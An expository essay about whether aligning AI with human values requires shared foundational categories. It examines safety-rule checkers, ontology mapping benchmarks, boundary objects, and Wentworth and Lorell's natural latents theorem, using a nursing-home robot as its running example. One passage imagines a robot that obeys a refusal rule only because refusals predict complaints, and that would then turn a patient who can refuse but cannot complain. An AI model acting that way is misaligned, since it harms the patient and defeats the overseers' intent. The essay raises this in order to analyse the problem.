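The proposal doesn't require a foundational ontology. The specification and the world model must use the same terms, and the people who approve the specification must understand those terms. The AI that makes the plans could represent the world differently, as long as the verifier can determine what the AI's actions would do.

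### Harm, consent and person

The kitchen rules list particular unsafe states instead of defining harm. This works well for fires and toxic fumes, which nearly everyone agrees are bad, but less well for a rule that classifies any child near a sharp object as being in danger. Wu and colleagues illustrate this rule with a picture of an adult guiding a toddler's hands as they cut vegetables. They think the robot should refuse to tidy the kitchen and alert someone. Many parents would disagree, and the rule doesn't account for supervision. Someone could add an exception, but BFO wouldn't help them decide how closely the adult has to watch.

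Some kinds of consent are easy to define. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) discusses a treasurer who may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent for amounts above $500. A program can check for that approval. A patient's consent to being turned is harder to check, because she has to understand what she is agreeing to and can change her mind halfway through. If the ontology defines consent as a signed form, the robot could turn her against her will and still comply with the rule. Shariff also points out that the person with formal authority in an organisation may not be the one who decides in practice, so even an invoice approval can mislead a program that has only the official rules.

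BFO leaves questions open even for "person", which looks like the easiest of the three terms. It classifies both a person and a bed as objects, which doesn't determine whether a patient in a permanent coma still has wishes the robot must respect, or whether a refusal she wrote ten years ago still counts.

Some researchers have therefore tried to formalise the values themselves. The engineering association IEEE published an ontological standard for ethically driven robots, IEEE 7007, in 2021. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents each value as a hierarchy, with an abstract label such as "fairness" at the top, more specific ideas below it, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Each item also has a number for its importance.

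Osman and d'Inverno's main example is an app through which people ask neighbours for help. A group of single mothers took fairness to mean that nobody should ask for more help than they offer. A group of volunteers who help older people rejected this, because the older people mostly needed help and had little to offer. The volunteers took fairness to mean sharing the work equally among themselves. Osman and d'Inverno conclude that there is "no universal value taxonomy for fairness" and let each group have its own. The method usefully makes such disagreements visible, but it fixes categories only within a group.

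A formula can also easily depart from its intended meaning. The printed definition of the single mothers' rule requires the ratio of requests for help to offers of help to be greater than 1. Someone who asks for help ten times and offers it twice satisfies this, although the rule was meant to discourage that behavior.

To score behaviour, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the importance of each property by how well the behaviour satisfies it, then take the average. Suppose the nursing home gives healthy skin an importance of 1 and respect for refusals an importance of 0.8, and satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. The forced turn satisfies the first completely and violates the second completely, so its score is

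(1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1)) / 2 = 0.1.

A positive score counts as aligned behaviour. The framework allows the home's staff to use a different formula, but they would first have to decide when a refusal outweighs a risk to health. They would have to make that moral decision with or without an ontology.

### Turning a scene into statements

Even a perfect rule has no effect unless the checker has the facts it needs to apply it. In the kitchen system, a model that handles both images and text supplies these facts by listing the objects in view, then describing the material and state of each, and then describing how they are arranged. On 30 test scenes, its list of objects was 76.3 per cent accurate, compared with 35.8 per cent for an alternative method. The main safety test instead used facts that a person had checked and corrected, so the hazard rate of zero applies to a robot that already has an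 accurate description of the room.

Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when facts are wrong or missing. They described a plate as both plastic and metallic, marked a cleaner's composition as unknown, and deleted a knife that the robot needed. The system responded safely every time, but these are errors that a reasoner can detect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the vision model could label a clear plastic bowl as glass. The facts would then still be consistent, so the checker would approve a plan that melts the bowl.

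Text raises the same difficulty. Tuan and Sanyal describe translating free text into OWL as error-prone. Sterling relies on other software to record outside events accurately, and the proofs don't cover that software.

Suppose the nursing home adds a rule that the robot must not turn a patient who refuses. A patient murmurs "not now, love" and pulls up her blanket. A program must decide whether that is a refusal before the rule can apply. No axiom lists all the ways a person can refuse, so the program must rely on a concept it has learned from examples. If its concept differs from the nurse's, the robot will break the rule even though every logical check succeeds. Newer vision and language models should make fewer such mistakes, but they would do so by learning concepts closer to human ones.

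So a checker with fixed categories also needs shared concepts, or a reliable translation, where facts enter it. The written categories still help when something goes wrong, because the nurse can see in the record that the program entered "no refusal" and know which judgement to correct. That would be much harder if a single network turned the sound of the patient's voice directly into movements of the robot's arm.

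### Narrow agreement for narrow jobs

Defenders of this approach can reply that people run safe kitchens without a complete theory of harm. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the world model doesn't have to be complete, and the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. The nursing home could agree on a few dozen rules about lifting, turning and washing. It could also tell the robot to treat any sign of reluctance as a refusal and call the nurse, without first settling the philosophical debate about consent.

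This is a good reply, and the drug-test example supports it. Sterling's system needs exact agreement about dates, tests and tiers, and the programme's regulations already supply most of that. But this is agreement on a domain ontology, which isn't enough if premise 3 is true.

Narrow rules also work only for narrow jobs. A robot that lifts patients can manage with rules about lifting. An assistant that also handles their letters, money and medical appointments would need rules for each of these and for how they affect one another, such as whether it may cancel an appointment to save a patient money. Its designers could have it ask a person whenever the rules don't settle a case. But Wu and colleagues worry that even a kitchen robot would be tiresome if it kept asking questions, and an assistant with wider duties would have many more to ask.

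## Mapping between different ontologies instead of sharing one

The nursing home and the robot's manufacturer may each already have an ontology that they are unwilling to give up. They can keep both and write down which terms in one correspond to which terms in the other, which is called ontology mapping. If this works reliably, premise 3 is false at least for written ontologies, because the two sides can understand each other without using the same foundational categories.

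### What a mapping contains

*Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a link as a term from each ontology, the relation between the two terms, and a number for the mapper's confidence. The relation is usually equivalence, but one term can also be narrower or broader than the other. If the home has the term "fall" and the manufacturer has only "incident", the home's term is narrower. A rule about incidents then covers every fall, but a rule about falls leaves out other kinds of incident.

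Some terms have no single counterpart. Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, give an example from two ontologies about academic conferences. One has the term "accepted paper". The other has no such term, so the link has to build one:

AcceptedPaper ≡ Paper ⊓ ∃hasDecision.Acceptance

In words, an accepted paper is a paper whose decision is an acceptance. Links like this are called complex correspondences, and an overseer would often need them. The robot's software might have entries for turns and refusals but none for a forced turn, which is a turn that goes against a refusal.

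Links that look right one at a time can contradict each other when combined. Suppose both ontologies have the terms "event" and "admission". For the home, an admission is an event, namely the arrival of a patient. For the manufacturer, an admission is a record, and nothing is both an event and a record. A program that goes by names will link "event" to "event" and "admission" to "admission", which gives:

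- HomeAdmission(x) → HomeEvent(x)
- HomeEvent(x) ↔ MakerEvent(x)
- HomeAdmission(x) ↔ MakerAdmission(x)
- MakerAdmission(x) → MakerRecord(x)
- ¬(MakerEvent(x) ∧ MakerRecord(x))

Any admission would then be both an event and a record, so there can't be any admissions. A reasoner will detect this contradiction but can't identify which link is wrong, because deleting the correct link between the two "event" terms would remove the contradiction just as well as deleting the mistaken one.

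### A patient who is wholly present and a patient who is spread out in time

Mapping should be hardest between ontologies that disagree about the most general categories. In *Comparing Information Exchange Standard and Basic Formal Ontology Design Patterns*, Bailey, Beverley and colleagues attempt such a mapping between BFO and IES4, a standard that British defence and security bodies use to exchange data. BFO treats a person as a continuant, wholly present at every moment of her life. IES4 treats a person, much like a process, as a stretch of space-time. She extends from birth to death, so only part of her is present at any moment.

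Suppose a patient called Ann has a fever on Tuesday. An ontology of the first kind can record this as HasFever(Ann, Tuesday), meaning that Ann has a fever at some time that day. An ontology of the second kind records that Ann's life has a part, called a state, which falls within Tuesday and is feverish. If h(x) is the whole life of person x, a single rule connects the two:

HasFever(x, t) ↔ ∃s (StateOf(s, h(x)) ∧ InPeriod(s, t) ∧ Feverish(s))

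The nurse gets the same answer from either system, although the two disagree about what Ann is.

Bailey and colleagues match patterns of entries in IES4 with patterns of entries in BFO. Simply equating the two "person" terms would fail, because persons in IES4 have temporal parts and persons in BFO don't. In their example, a single IES4 entry for a man called John Doe corresponds to five entries in BFO: the man, his history, the region of space-time that his history occupies, and the spatial and temporal regions that go with it. Once people have worked out such patterns, software could expand or contract the data automatically.

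Mapping "patient" takes more care. IES4 represents an investigator as a state of a person, the part of her life in which she does that job, and it would presumably treat patients the same way. If Ann stays at the home twice in one year, IES4 would then have two patient states, while BFO would have one person who takes on the patient role twice. Someone who asks how many patients the home treated could get two from one system and one from the other. Once somebody notices the problem, a good mapping can avoid it by counting the people the states belong to.

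IES4 also includes merely possible things without marking them as merely possible. Without a correction, the mapping could turn a fall that Ann might have had into one that she did have in BFO. Bailey and colleagues add a class for actual things to prevent this in their example. They describe their correspondences as plausible rather than proven, and they leave open whether everything in one ontology has a counterpart in the other. Their result still counts against premise 3, since they could translate facts about people between ontologies with different accounts of what a person is.

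### How well programs find the links

Bailey and colleagues worked by hand, which is slow for ontologies with thousands of terms. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared automatic systems almost every year since 2004, and 20 took part in 2025. The organisers check each system's links against a reference list. Precision is the share of the system's links that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the system finds. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report these results for the system with the best F-measure in each task:

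| Task | System | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and human anatomy | Matcha | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Organising conferences | ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Recycling and reuse of materials | LogMap | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Conferences, in different languages | LSMatch-Multilingual | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Broader, narrower and overlapping terms | LogMap-Bio | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

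The anatomy result is impressive, but anatomists on both sides use much the same names. A program that only links identical names finds 62 per cent of the correct links, with almost no errors. Matcha found 82 per cent of the links that program missed. Its mapping made some classes contradictory, as did the mappings from six of the other ten systems. Matcha was the only entrant in a hand-checked test of complex correspondences, and it got none right.

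Many of the remaining errors come from relying on names. In the recycling task, all four systems linked terms just because they had a word in common, and Matcha's highest-confidence links were all wrong. Another task used entries that each combined a drug, a genetic factor and an effect on patients but had no names of their own. LogMap found no links between these entries until the organisers added names, and then changing the drugs, genes and effects made no difference to its output. This is a serious limitation for mapping an AI's world model in the same way, since the parts of a neural network don't come with names.

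Language models can help where the names differ. Lushnei and colleagues took the links that LogMap marked as uncertain in nine biomedical tasks and asked language models whether the two terms in each link meant the same thing, giving them the terms' synonyms and a broader term for each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 82 per cent of the correct links and rejected 73 per cent of the incorrect ones, whereas LogMap on its own rejected only 24 per cent of the incorrect ones. Average precision over the whole mapping rose from 0.81 to 0.85, while recall fell from 0.69 to 0.68. A simulated expert who gave random wrong answers a fifth of the time achieved roughly the same results. Newer models should be more accurate, but this method cannot recover correct links that LogMap never proposed.

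The models might have seen the reference lists during training. Lushnei and colleagues checked this on one task by asking about the terms' code numbers alone, and the model did no better than chance. Good results on OAEI's tests also might not carry over to other mappings. According to *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), Macilenti and colleagues (2024) applied a prompting method that had worked on those tests to a larger, unpublished mapping, where it lost most of its accuracy. They attributed the drop to the larger number of candidates and the presence of broader and narrower links.

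Linking a term to a broader one is still the main weakness of ontology mapping. In *AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), several language-model agents looked for an equivalent term in the other ontology and, if they found none, climbed its hierarchy to find the nearest broader one. On four pairs of ontologies about medicine and food, the agents found the right equivalent for 75 to 98 per cent of the terms that had one, but the nearest broader term for only 17 to 51 per cent of the others. The marking was strict, since a correct but more general term counted as wrong. But a word like "harm" probably has no exact equivalent in a robot's vocabulary, so a mapping for overseers would depend heavily on links to broader terms.

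Some systems pass doubtful cases to a person. *KROMA* (Nguyen, Barcelos and colleagues, 2025) asks a language model whether two concepts match and how confident it is, then sends unsure or conflicting answers to an expert. This helps only if the expert is reliable. In an OAEI test on the conference ontologies, the matching system ALIN's F-measure rose from 0.67 to 0.79 when a simulated expert answered all its questions correctly. When the expert got a fifth of them wrong, the F-measure was 0.64, lower than without the expert.

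### How people cooperate with different categories

People have managed to work together across such differences without any written mapping. A 1989 study by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer describes one case, the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. The museum's director wanted evidence about how environments shape evolution, its patron wanted to preserve a record of California's vanishing wildlife, and many of the trappers who supplied animals wanted money. Star and Griesemer called the things that connected these groups "boundary objects". Each group can use a boundary object, such as a labelled dead animal, in its own way, but all can recognise it as the same thing. The groups shared the specimens, the maps and a standard procedure for recording where and when each animal was caught, but not a theory of what a specimen was or a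 reason for wanting it.

The historian Peter Galison describes "trading zones" in *Image and Logic* (1997), his history of particle physics. At the American laboratory that developed radar during the Second World War, physicists thought about the electromagnetic fields inside a device, while radio engineers thought about circuits. The physicists learned to present their calculations as equivalent circuits, which the engineers could use without following the field theory. Galison compares the result to a pidgin, a simplified language that people develop to trade. The two groups shared this limited language and the equipment, but each kept its own broader picture of what it was working on.

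The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar point about law and politics in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People can agree to protect an endangered species even if one believes nature has value in itself, another worries about ecosystems, and a third hopes for new medicines. They share a decision, and often a modest principle behind it, but no general theory. Sunstein thinks judges are often right to settle for this kind of agreement, since they have limited time and have to work with colleagues who disagree with them.

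None of these groups shared a foundational ontology. The museum had something like a small domain ontology in its labelling procedure, and the radar laboratory had one in its way of drawing circuits. Sunstein's cases are closer to common checks, because people agree on what to do in a particular case without settling the reasons.

### Whether alignment needs a language

All three kinds of cooperation relied on people being able to talk to each other. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024) argues that linguistic communication is also necessary, though not sufficient, for robust value alignment in AI.

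LaCroix's main argument treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). In economists' models, a principal who has all the agent's information can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal would have done, even if the agent wants something else. Two parties with identical goals can still fail if they lack information. For example, if one picks a number and both win a prize when the other names it, they will usually lose unless they can communicate. He concludes that misalignment is mainly a problem of missing information. More complex information needs a richer communication channel, and no other channel is as flexible as language.

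This argument has two gaps. A contract controls an agent only if someone can enforce it, so a head nurse who knew everything about the robot's intentions would still need a switch to stop it. Language may also not be the only rich source of information about those intentions, since engineers who could read the robot's plans directly from its network would not need a conversation to learn them. LaCroix's weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for aligning values, is easier to accept.

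He also supports it with an argument about fixed goals. Programmers give most systems an objective that doesn't change, although people's values do. A system could instead infer what people want from their behaviour, but many different goals can explain the same behaviour, and in a dangerous situation there may be no time to watch people, which takes longer than asking them.

LaCroix also thinks that language models don't meet his condition, because their output is literally meaningless. That is hard to reconcile with how well current models carry out long and unusual instructions. But he adds that a functional understanding of language would be enough for some forms of misalignment, and current models are at least much closer to meeting that standard than he suggests.

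His argument doesn't support premise 3 even if it succeeds. Two nurses can tell each other that a patient is frightened even if one believes in immortal souls and the other doesn't. They need to mean roughly the same thing by "frightened", which requires shared concepts or a good translation.

### From people to AI

The trappers and zoologists managed without common foundational categories, but that doesn't by itself show that people and AI systems can too, because the trappers and zoologists had a great deal else in common. They had the same senses, so they could point at an animal and expect each other to see one animal rather than a collection of parts. They had all felt hunger, cold and pain. They had also spent years learning to notice a puzzled look, ask what someone meant and try again. If the museum's director sent back a badly labelled specimen with a complaint, the trapper would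 understand what had gone wrong.

An AI may have some of this in another form. A robot with cameras can see the patient the nurse is pointing at, and a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who know what pain is like. That may be enough for the model to predict what people will call painful, but it is less clear whether it would notice a misunderstanding that nobody points out. LaCroix observes that people with little common ground need richer language to compensate, and he expects a superintelligent AI to have very little common ground with us. But language can't fully replace common ground, because people learn what many words mean through it, by attending to the same things together.

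Incompletely theorized agreements are also riskier with a partner whose reasons are unfamiliar. Suppose the nurse and the robot both accept the rule that nobody should turn a patient who refuses. The nurse accepts it because patients should have a say in what happens to their bodies, while the robot follows it because refusals predict complaints. They will usually agree, but the robot's reason doesn't cover a patient who can refuse with a gesture but can't complain. Another nurse with an odd theory of consent would probably still hesitate to turn this patient, because she can imagine being held down herself. The robot may have nothing similar to make it hesitate, so its overseers would need to find out why it follows the rule before such a patient arrives.

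## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

A nurse and a robot can follow the same rule for different reasons. They can also make all the same predictions while explaining events in different terms. If their predictions agree, can the nurse's concepts always be translated into the robot's? Philosophers debated versions of this question long before anyone asked it about AI, and a recent theorem resolves it for some concepts.

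### Quine and Davidson

In 1975, Quine wrote about theories that fit all the same observations but describe the world differently. One of his examples, taken from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, compares an infinite space full of rigid objects with a finite space in which everything, rulers included, shrinks as it moves away from the centre. Nobody could tell the two apart by measuring. The difference is harmless because anyone can turn one description into the other by redefining "length". Quine was more interested in the possibility of rival theories that nobody could reconcile in this way.

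If Quine was right, an AI could predict everything a nurse can observe and have nothing in its world model that corresponds to harm, and more tests of its predictions wouldn't reveal this. Engineers have an advantage over Quine's linguist because they can examine the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that only reproduces a network's outputs from one whose steps match the network's internal steps. They argue that there is a fact about which explanation matches the internal steps. But that explanation could still be in terms that no nurse would recognise.

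In his 1974 paper "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a conceptual scheme wholly untranslatable into ours makes no sense. To treat a creature's noises as statements, we have to work out what it means and what it believes at the same time, and we can do that only by assuming that it is right about most things. If every attempt at translation failed, we would have no reason to think it was saying anything.

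Davidson's argument offers some reassurance about an AI that answers questions and follows instructions, since people already interpret most of what it says. It is less helpful for working out what the AI means by a single word. Davidson held that where translation partly fails, nothing sharply separates a difference in concepts from a difference in opinion. If the robot says that the forced turn did no harm, the nurse may be unable to tell whether it means something else by "harm" or is wrong about the patient. The argument is also about interpreting what speakers say, and the quantities inside a network don't state anything. A system could therefore talk in ordinary English while planning its movements with quantities that nobody has translated.

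### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect more than Davidson's minimum. In Wentworth's summary, to abstract is to keep the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. A nurse down the corridor needs to know where a bed is and roughly how heavy it is. The vibrations of its atoms make no difference to her. The hypothesis combines three claims:

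1. For most things in the world, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than a full description.
2. Most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind.
3. A wide range of minds arrive at approximately the same summaries.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. If the first and third were true and the second false, AI systems would agree with one another about a set of concepts that people don't use. Even if all three are true, "most" human concepts might not include harm or consent. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, also separate the general claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of what those abstractions are; the general claim could be right even if his account is wrong.

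*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) begins with Quine's problem and points out that people seem to overcome it all the time. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which can't rule out every strange meaning, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. This is good evidence that human minds divide up the world in similar ways, but human babies have similar brains, so it may not extend to other kinds of minds. Wentworth and Lorell also cite similarities between neural networks. They wanted to add a guarantee, so they looked for conditions under which one agent's concept must be translatable into another's.

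### The theorem

Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is an AI. Each has a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of space or the same region at two times. Alice explains them with a latent variable A, and Bob explains them with B, which can be a single quantity or everything in his model taken together. The theorem uses three conditions.

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
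- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent explains the whole connection between the observables. Once you know B, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | B) = P(X₁ | B) × P(X₂ | B). The same must be true of A.
- **Redundancy.** Each observable is enough by itself to reveal Alice's latent. In symbols, A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent is one that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell prove that when the first two conditions are met, Alice can be sure that A is a function of B, whatever B is, if and only if A is a natural latent.

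Their standard example is the temperature of Wentworth's gas in a box, once the gas has settled down. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks, each with an enormous number of molecules. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk, so temperature is redundant. Collisions quickly scramble everything else, so once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of the other. Temperature therefore also mediates. Bob may never have heard of temperature and may track the average energy of a molecule instead, but anyone can calculate Alice's temperature from that average.

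A mediator determines anything redundant. Given any particular value of Bob's B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, because B mediates between them. So f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both are equal to A, so A must be independent of itself, which is possible only if A has just one possible value for that value of B. A is therefore a function of B.

Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses. He might use X₁, which counts as a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁ again. For the guarantee to cover this case, A must be a function of X₁. Bob might equally use X₂, so A must also be a function of X₂. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

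The "only" applies to latents that already mediate. Without that restriction, a constant would also qualify, because anyone can translate a concept that has the same value in every situation. The first half of the proof doesn't use the assumption that A mediates. This helps an overseer, because the AI's latents don't have to be natural. They do have to explain the connection between the observables, and her own concept has to be redundant.

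Top-level categories such as objects and processes do not appear in the theorem. When its conditions are met, translation is possible without fixed foundational categories, so premise 3 is false.

### A coin and a small error

Real concepts seldom satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B, so it is zero when B settles A completely. I(X₁; X₂ | B) is the amount that X₁ still reveals about X₂ once B is known, which is the mediation error. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a compact proof of a bound that amounts to this:

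H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂).

The bound comes from adding two parts of the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. The part that learning X₁ wouldn't resolve is at most H(A | X₁). The part that it would resolve can exceed the information X₁ gives about X₂, with B known, by at most H(A | X₂), which is small because X₂ nearly determines A.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with a biased coin. Carol doesn't know the coin's bias, which is its chance of landing heads, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, records the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches of flips, B the bias, and A the median of the first batch.

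The bias is an exact mediator, because the flips are independent once it is known. The median is only approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly but the second could have a different majority. The majorities have a serious chance of differing only when the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt for about 6 per cent of the possible values of the bias, and there it is nearly as uncertain as a fair coin toss. That suggests an error of around 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

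Wentworth and Lorell's general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, so it allows 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median for someone who knows the bias. Counting each redundancy error once lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. An agent who thinks in terms of bias can therefore tell Carol which side came up more often with very little doubt.

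The translation works in only one direction. You can't work out the bias from Carol's median, since a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time nearly always gives the same median as one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. This may be enough for an overseer, who needs to calculate her concepts from the AI's but can leave the AI's finer distinctions untranslated.

### Two bits with no shared concept

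Now suppose a nurse judges from a patient's face whether the patient is distressed, while a robot judges from the patient's voice. Each answers "distressed" half the time, and they agree 90 per cent of the time, so their judgements, X₁ and X₂, can be treated as two correlated fair bits.

The two bits have no exact natural latent. If A is a function f₁ of the face bit alone and also a function f₂ of the voice bit alone, then f₁(0) must equal both f₂(0) and f₂(1), because all four combinations of face and voice sometimes occur. The same is true of f₁(1), so A has to be a constant. A constant can't explain the 0.531 bits of information that the two bits share.

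What about an approximate natural latent? Here are three candidates, with errors in bits.

| Latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty given the face | Uncertainty given the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| The face itself | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| A hidden fair bit | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

With the face as the latent, the redundancy error is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits, eight times the error in the coin example. If the robot uses the voice as its own latent, it meets every condition on its side, but its best translation of the nurse's "distressed" is still wrong one time in ten.

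The hidden bit in the last row is the patient's true state, which the face and voice each indicate with an error rate of about 5 per cent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this bit to a 1975 result by the information theorist Aaron Wyner. The hidden bit is the simplest variable that fully explains the agreement between the two signs, and it carries 0.873 bits of information about them, well above the 0.531 bits they share. Exact natural latents exist only when these two figures are equal and both observers can determine all the information the signs share. One per cent of random noise is enough to prevent that, so the approximate version of the theorem is the one that matters in practice.

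Repeated observation helps when the thing observed lasts. If the patient is in the same state all evening and the errors are independent, the majority of three readings from either source is wrong only about 0.8 per cent of the time. Temperature works so well because each chunk of gas provides a vast number of readings. A moment of fear that shows once on her face is much harder because it provides only one.

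More data doesn't remove every error, though. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) considers two observers who each see a separate long run of rolls from the same biased die. Either observer could still learn about half a bit about the exact bias from the other's run, however long the runs are, because doubling the data always halves the variance of an estimate. For pairs of measurements that follow a bell curve and are almost perfectly correlated, the best compromise between the two kinds of error leaves each at about a fifth of a bit. According to the paper, two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. That's true in this technical sense, but it needn't worry an overseer much, because two excellent estimates of a bias can differ by half a bit and still agree to three decimal places. Agents can translate coarse concepts, such as which side came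 up more often, with almost no loss.

Some latents, like the hidden bit, are uncertain even to someone who has seen all the evidence. Wentworth and Lorell announced in 2025 that an approximate natural latent of this kind always implies a definite one, then found a fatal flaw in their proof. A new proof appeared in August 2026. A comment on *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* explains that a stricter version, which allows the definite latent no extra mediation error, fails.

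### What the agents must already share

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observables, but they can disagree about everything else. This is still a demanding condition. If a robot is bought because it predicts pressure sores better than nurses do, its predictions will sometimes differ from theirs.

Two agents can make nearly equal predictions without having nearly equivalent concepts, as Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). For example, suppose a cable carries million-bit messages. Alice is almost certain that the output is a perfect copy of the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each allows a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ that the other is right. Their predictions are therefore only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. Yet Alice's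 natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and Bob's is empty because he sees no relationship between input and output to explain.

Readers objected that Alice and Bob aren't close to agreeing in any ordinary sense, because they expect different results from almost every message. If the readers are right, the example mostly shows that its measure of agreement is poor.

The objection seems fair, but another reader pointed out that a short report of one decisive experiment can make neuroscientists reorganise their whole picture of the brain. An AI that reads such a report could likewise change its concepts a great deal after learning very little. Wentworth and Lorell found a different way to construct the latents that handles the cable better, but the upper bound they could guarantee on the error grows with the number of observables.

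In the discussion below *Natural Latents*, Wentworth confirmed that the 2025 theorem isn't always robust when predictions agree only approximately, though he said a version based on the lengths of computer programs is. According to one reader, a robust version would guarantee an approximate mapping from a superintelligent system's latents to people's wherever the system isn't much better than people at prediction. The guarantee would be weakest where the system was furthest ahead at prediction, which is also where people would find it hardest to check its work.

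The agents must also divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. Suppose a nurse records a patient's temperature every morning and evening. The two readings tend to rise and fall together, so she looks for something that explains both, such as a fever. A robot stores the same data as the day's average and the difference between the readings. If both readings vary equally and follow a bell curve, the average and the difference are statistically independent. The robot has lost no information, but with no correlation to explain, it has no reason to form the concept of a fever.

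Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised the programme for depending on a choice of variables in this way. The usual defence is that physics supplies the choice, because things mostly affect what is near them and every observer receives information from separate places and times. That is plausible for beds and bodies, but less clear for a system that learns from text, accounts and medical records, which don't come divided into regions of space. The theorem requires agents to share a choice of variables, though not a foundational ontology.

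### From existence to use

The theorem proves that a function from B to A exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it or guarantee that a person could understand it. If Bob stored the temperature in encrypted form, Alice's temperature would still be a function of his latent, but she couldn't calculate it without the key. There is no reason to expect a network to encrypt its concepts, but it may spread one across thousands of numbers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents, and that this is hard.

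Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise well. They argue that attempts to explain networks by their internal mechanisms are hopeless without it. Natural latents don't supply this further assumption. In the discussion of the theorem, Wentworth himself wrote that anyone trying to apply it directly to large language models is probably very confused about both the theorem and the models.

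*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) points out that even with a translation, the robot's goals would still have to be connected to the human concepts.

### Consent and dignity

Nobody has shown that "consent" or "dignity" is a natural latent. Suppose X₁ is what a patient says when the robot offers to turn her, and X₂ is what she does five minutes later when it touches her arm. Redundancy requires that either one alone be enough to tell whether she consents, but she may say nothing, say yes out of politeness, or change her mind. Mediation requires that her consent explain everything that connects her words with her movements, but pain, deafness and sedation also affect both.

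Failure of redundancy is serious, but failure of mediation matters less, because a human concept needs only redundancy to be a function of the AI's mediators. One reader of the theorem observed that people often care about things that typical sensors come nowhere near determining. The pointers problem arises for the same reason, since people care about the actual state of hidden things.

Some concepts also seem to depend on who is using them. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the natural abstraction hypothesis on grounds similar to those of an earlier essay that called natural abstractions observer-dependent. Even "behind" depends on where somebody is looking from, and "contaminate" depends on somebody wanting a thing kept clean. "Dignity" probably depends on people in more ways than either. Yudkowsky has a similar doubt about concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up.

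However, people's use of a concept can make it more natural. Hospitals, courts and families all care about consent, so forms, judgments, training manuals and bedside arguments each contain a good deal of evidence about what people mean by it. Learning the concept would also help an AI predict those people. This makes the general concept more likely to be redundant, but it doesn't make it any easier to tell from one murmur whether a particular patient consents.

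### Condensation

A single latent between two observables is a very simple world model. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers models with many latents at different levels. According to *Elementary condensation*, the theory's claim is roughly that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data, and that any two agents who organise the data well enough will agree on it.

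The latents are like notebooks in a nursing home's office. Each notebook has a label that lists the patients it helps to describe. One about the building's heating might list everybody, one about an infection might list the six patients on one corridor, and each patient has her own notebook. To answer a question about some of the patients, a clerk fetches every notebook that lists any of them. The score for that question is the total information in those notebooks, not counting anything a more general notebook already covers. The score can't be less than the information in the answer. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this minimum for every group of patients.

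This rewards organisation as well as brevity. A single notebook about everyone could be as compact as possible and still be a poor way to answer a question about one patient. But if every patient's notebook repeated the facts about the infection, answering a question about the whole corridor would involve more text than necessary.

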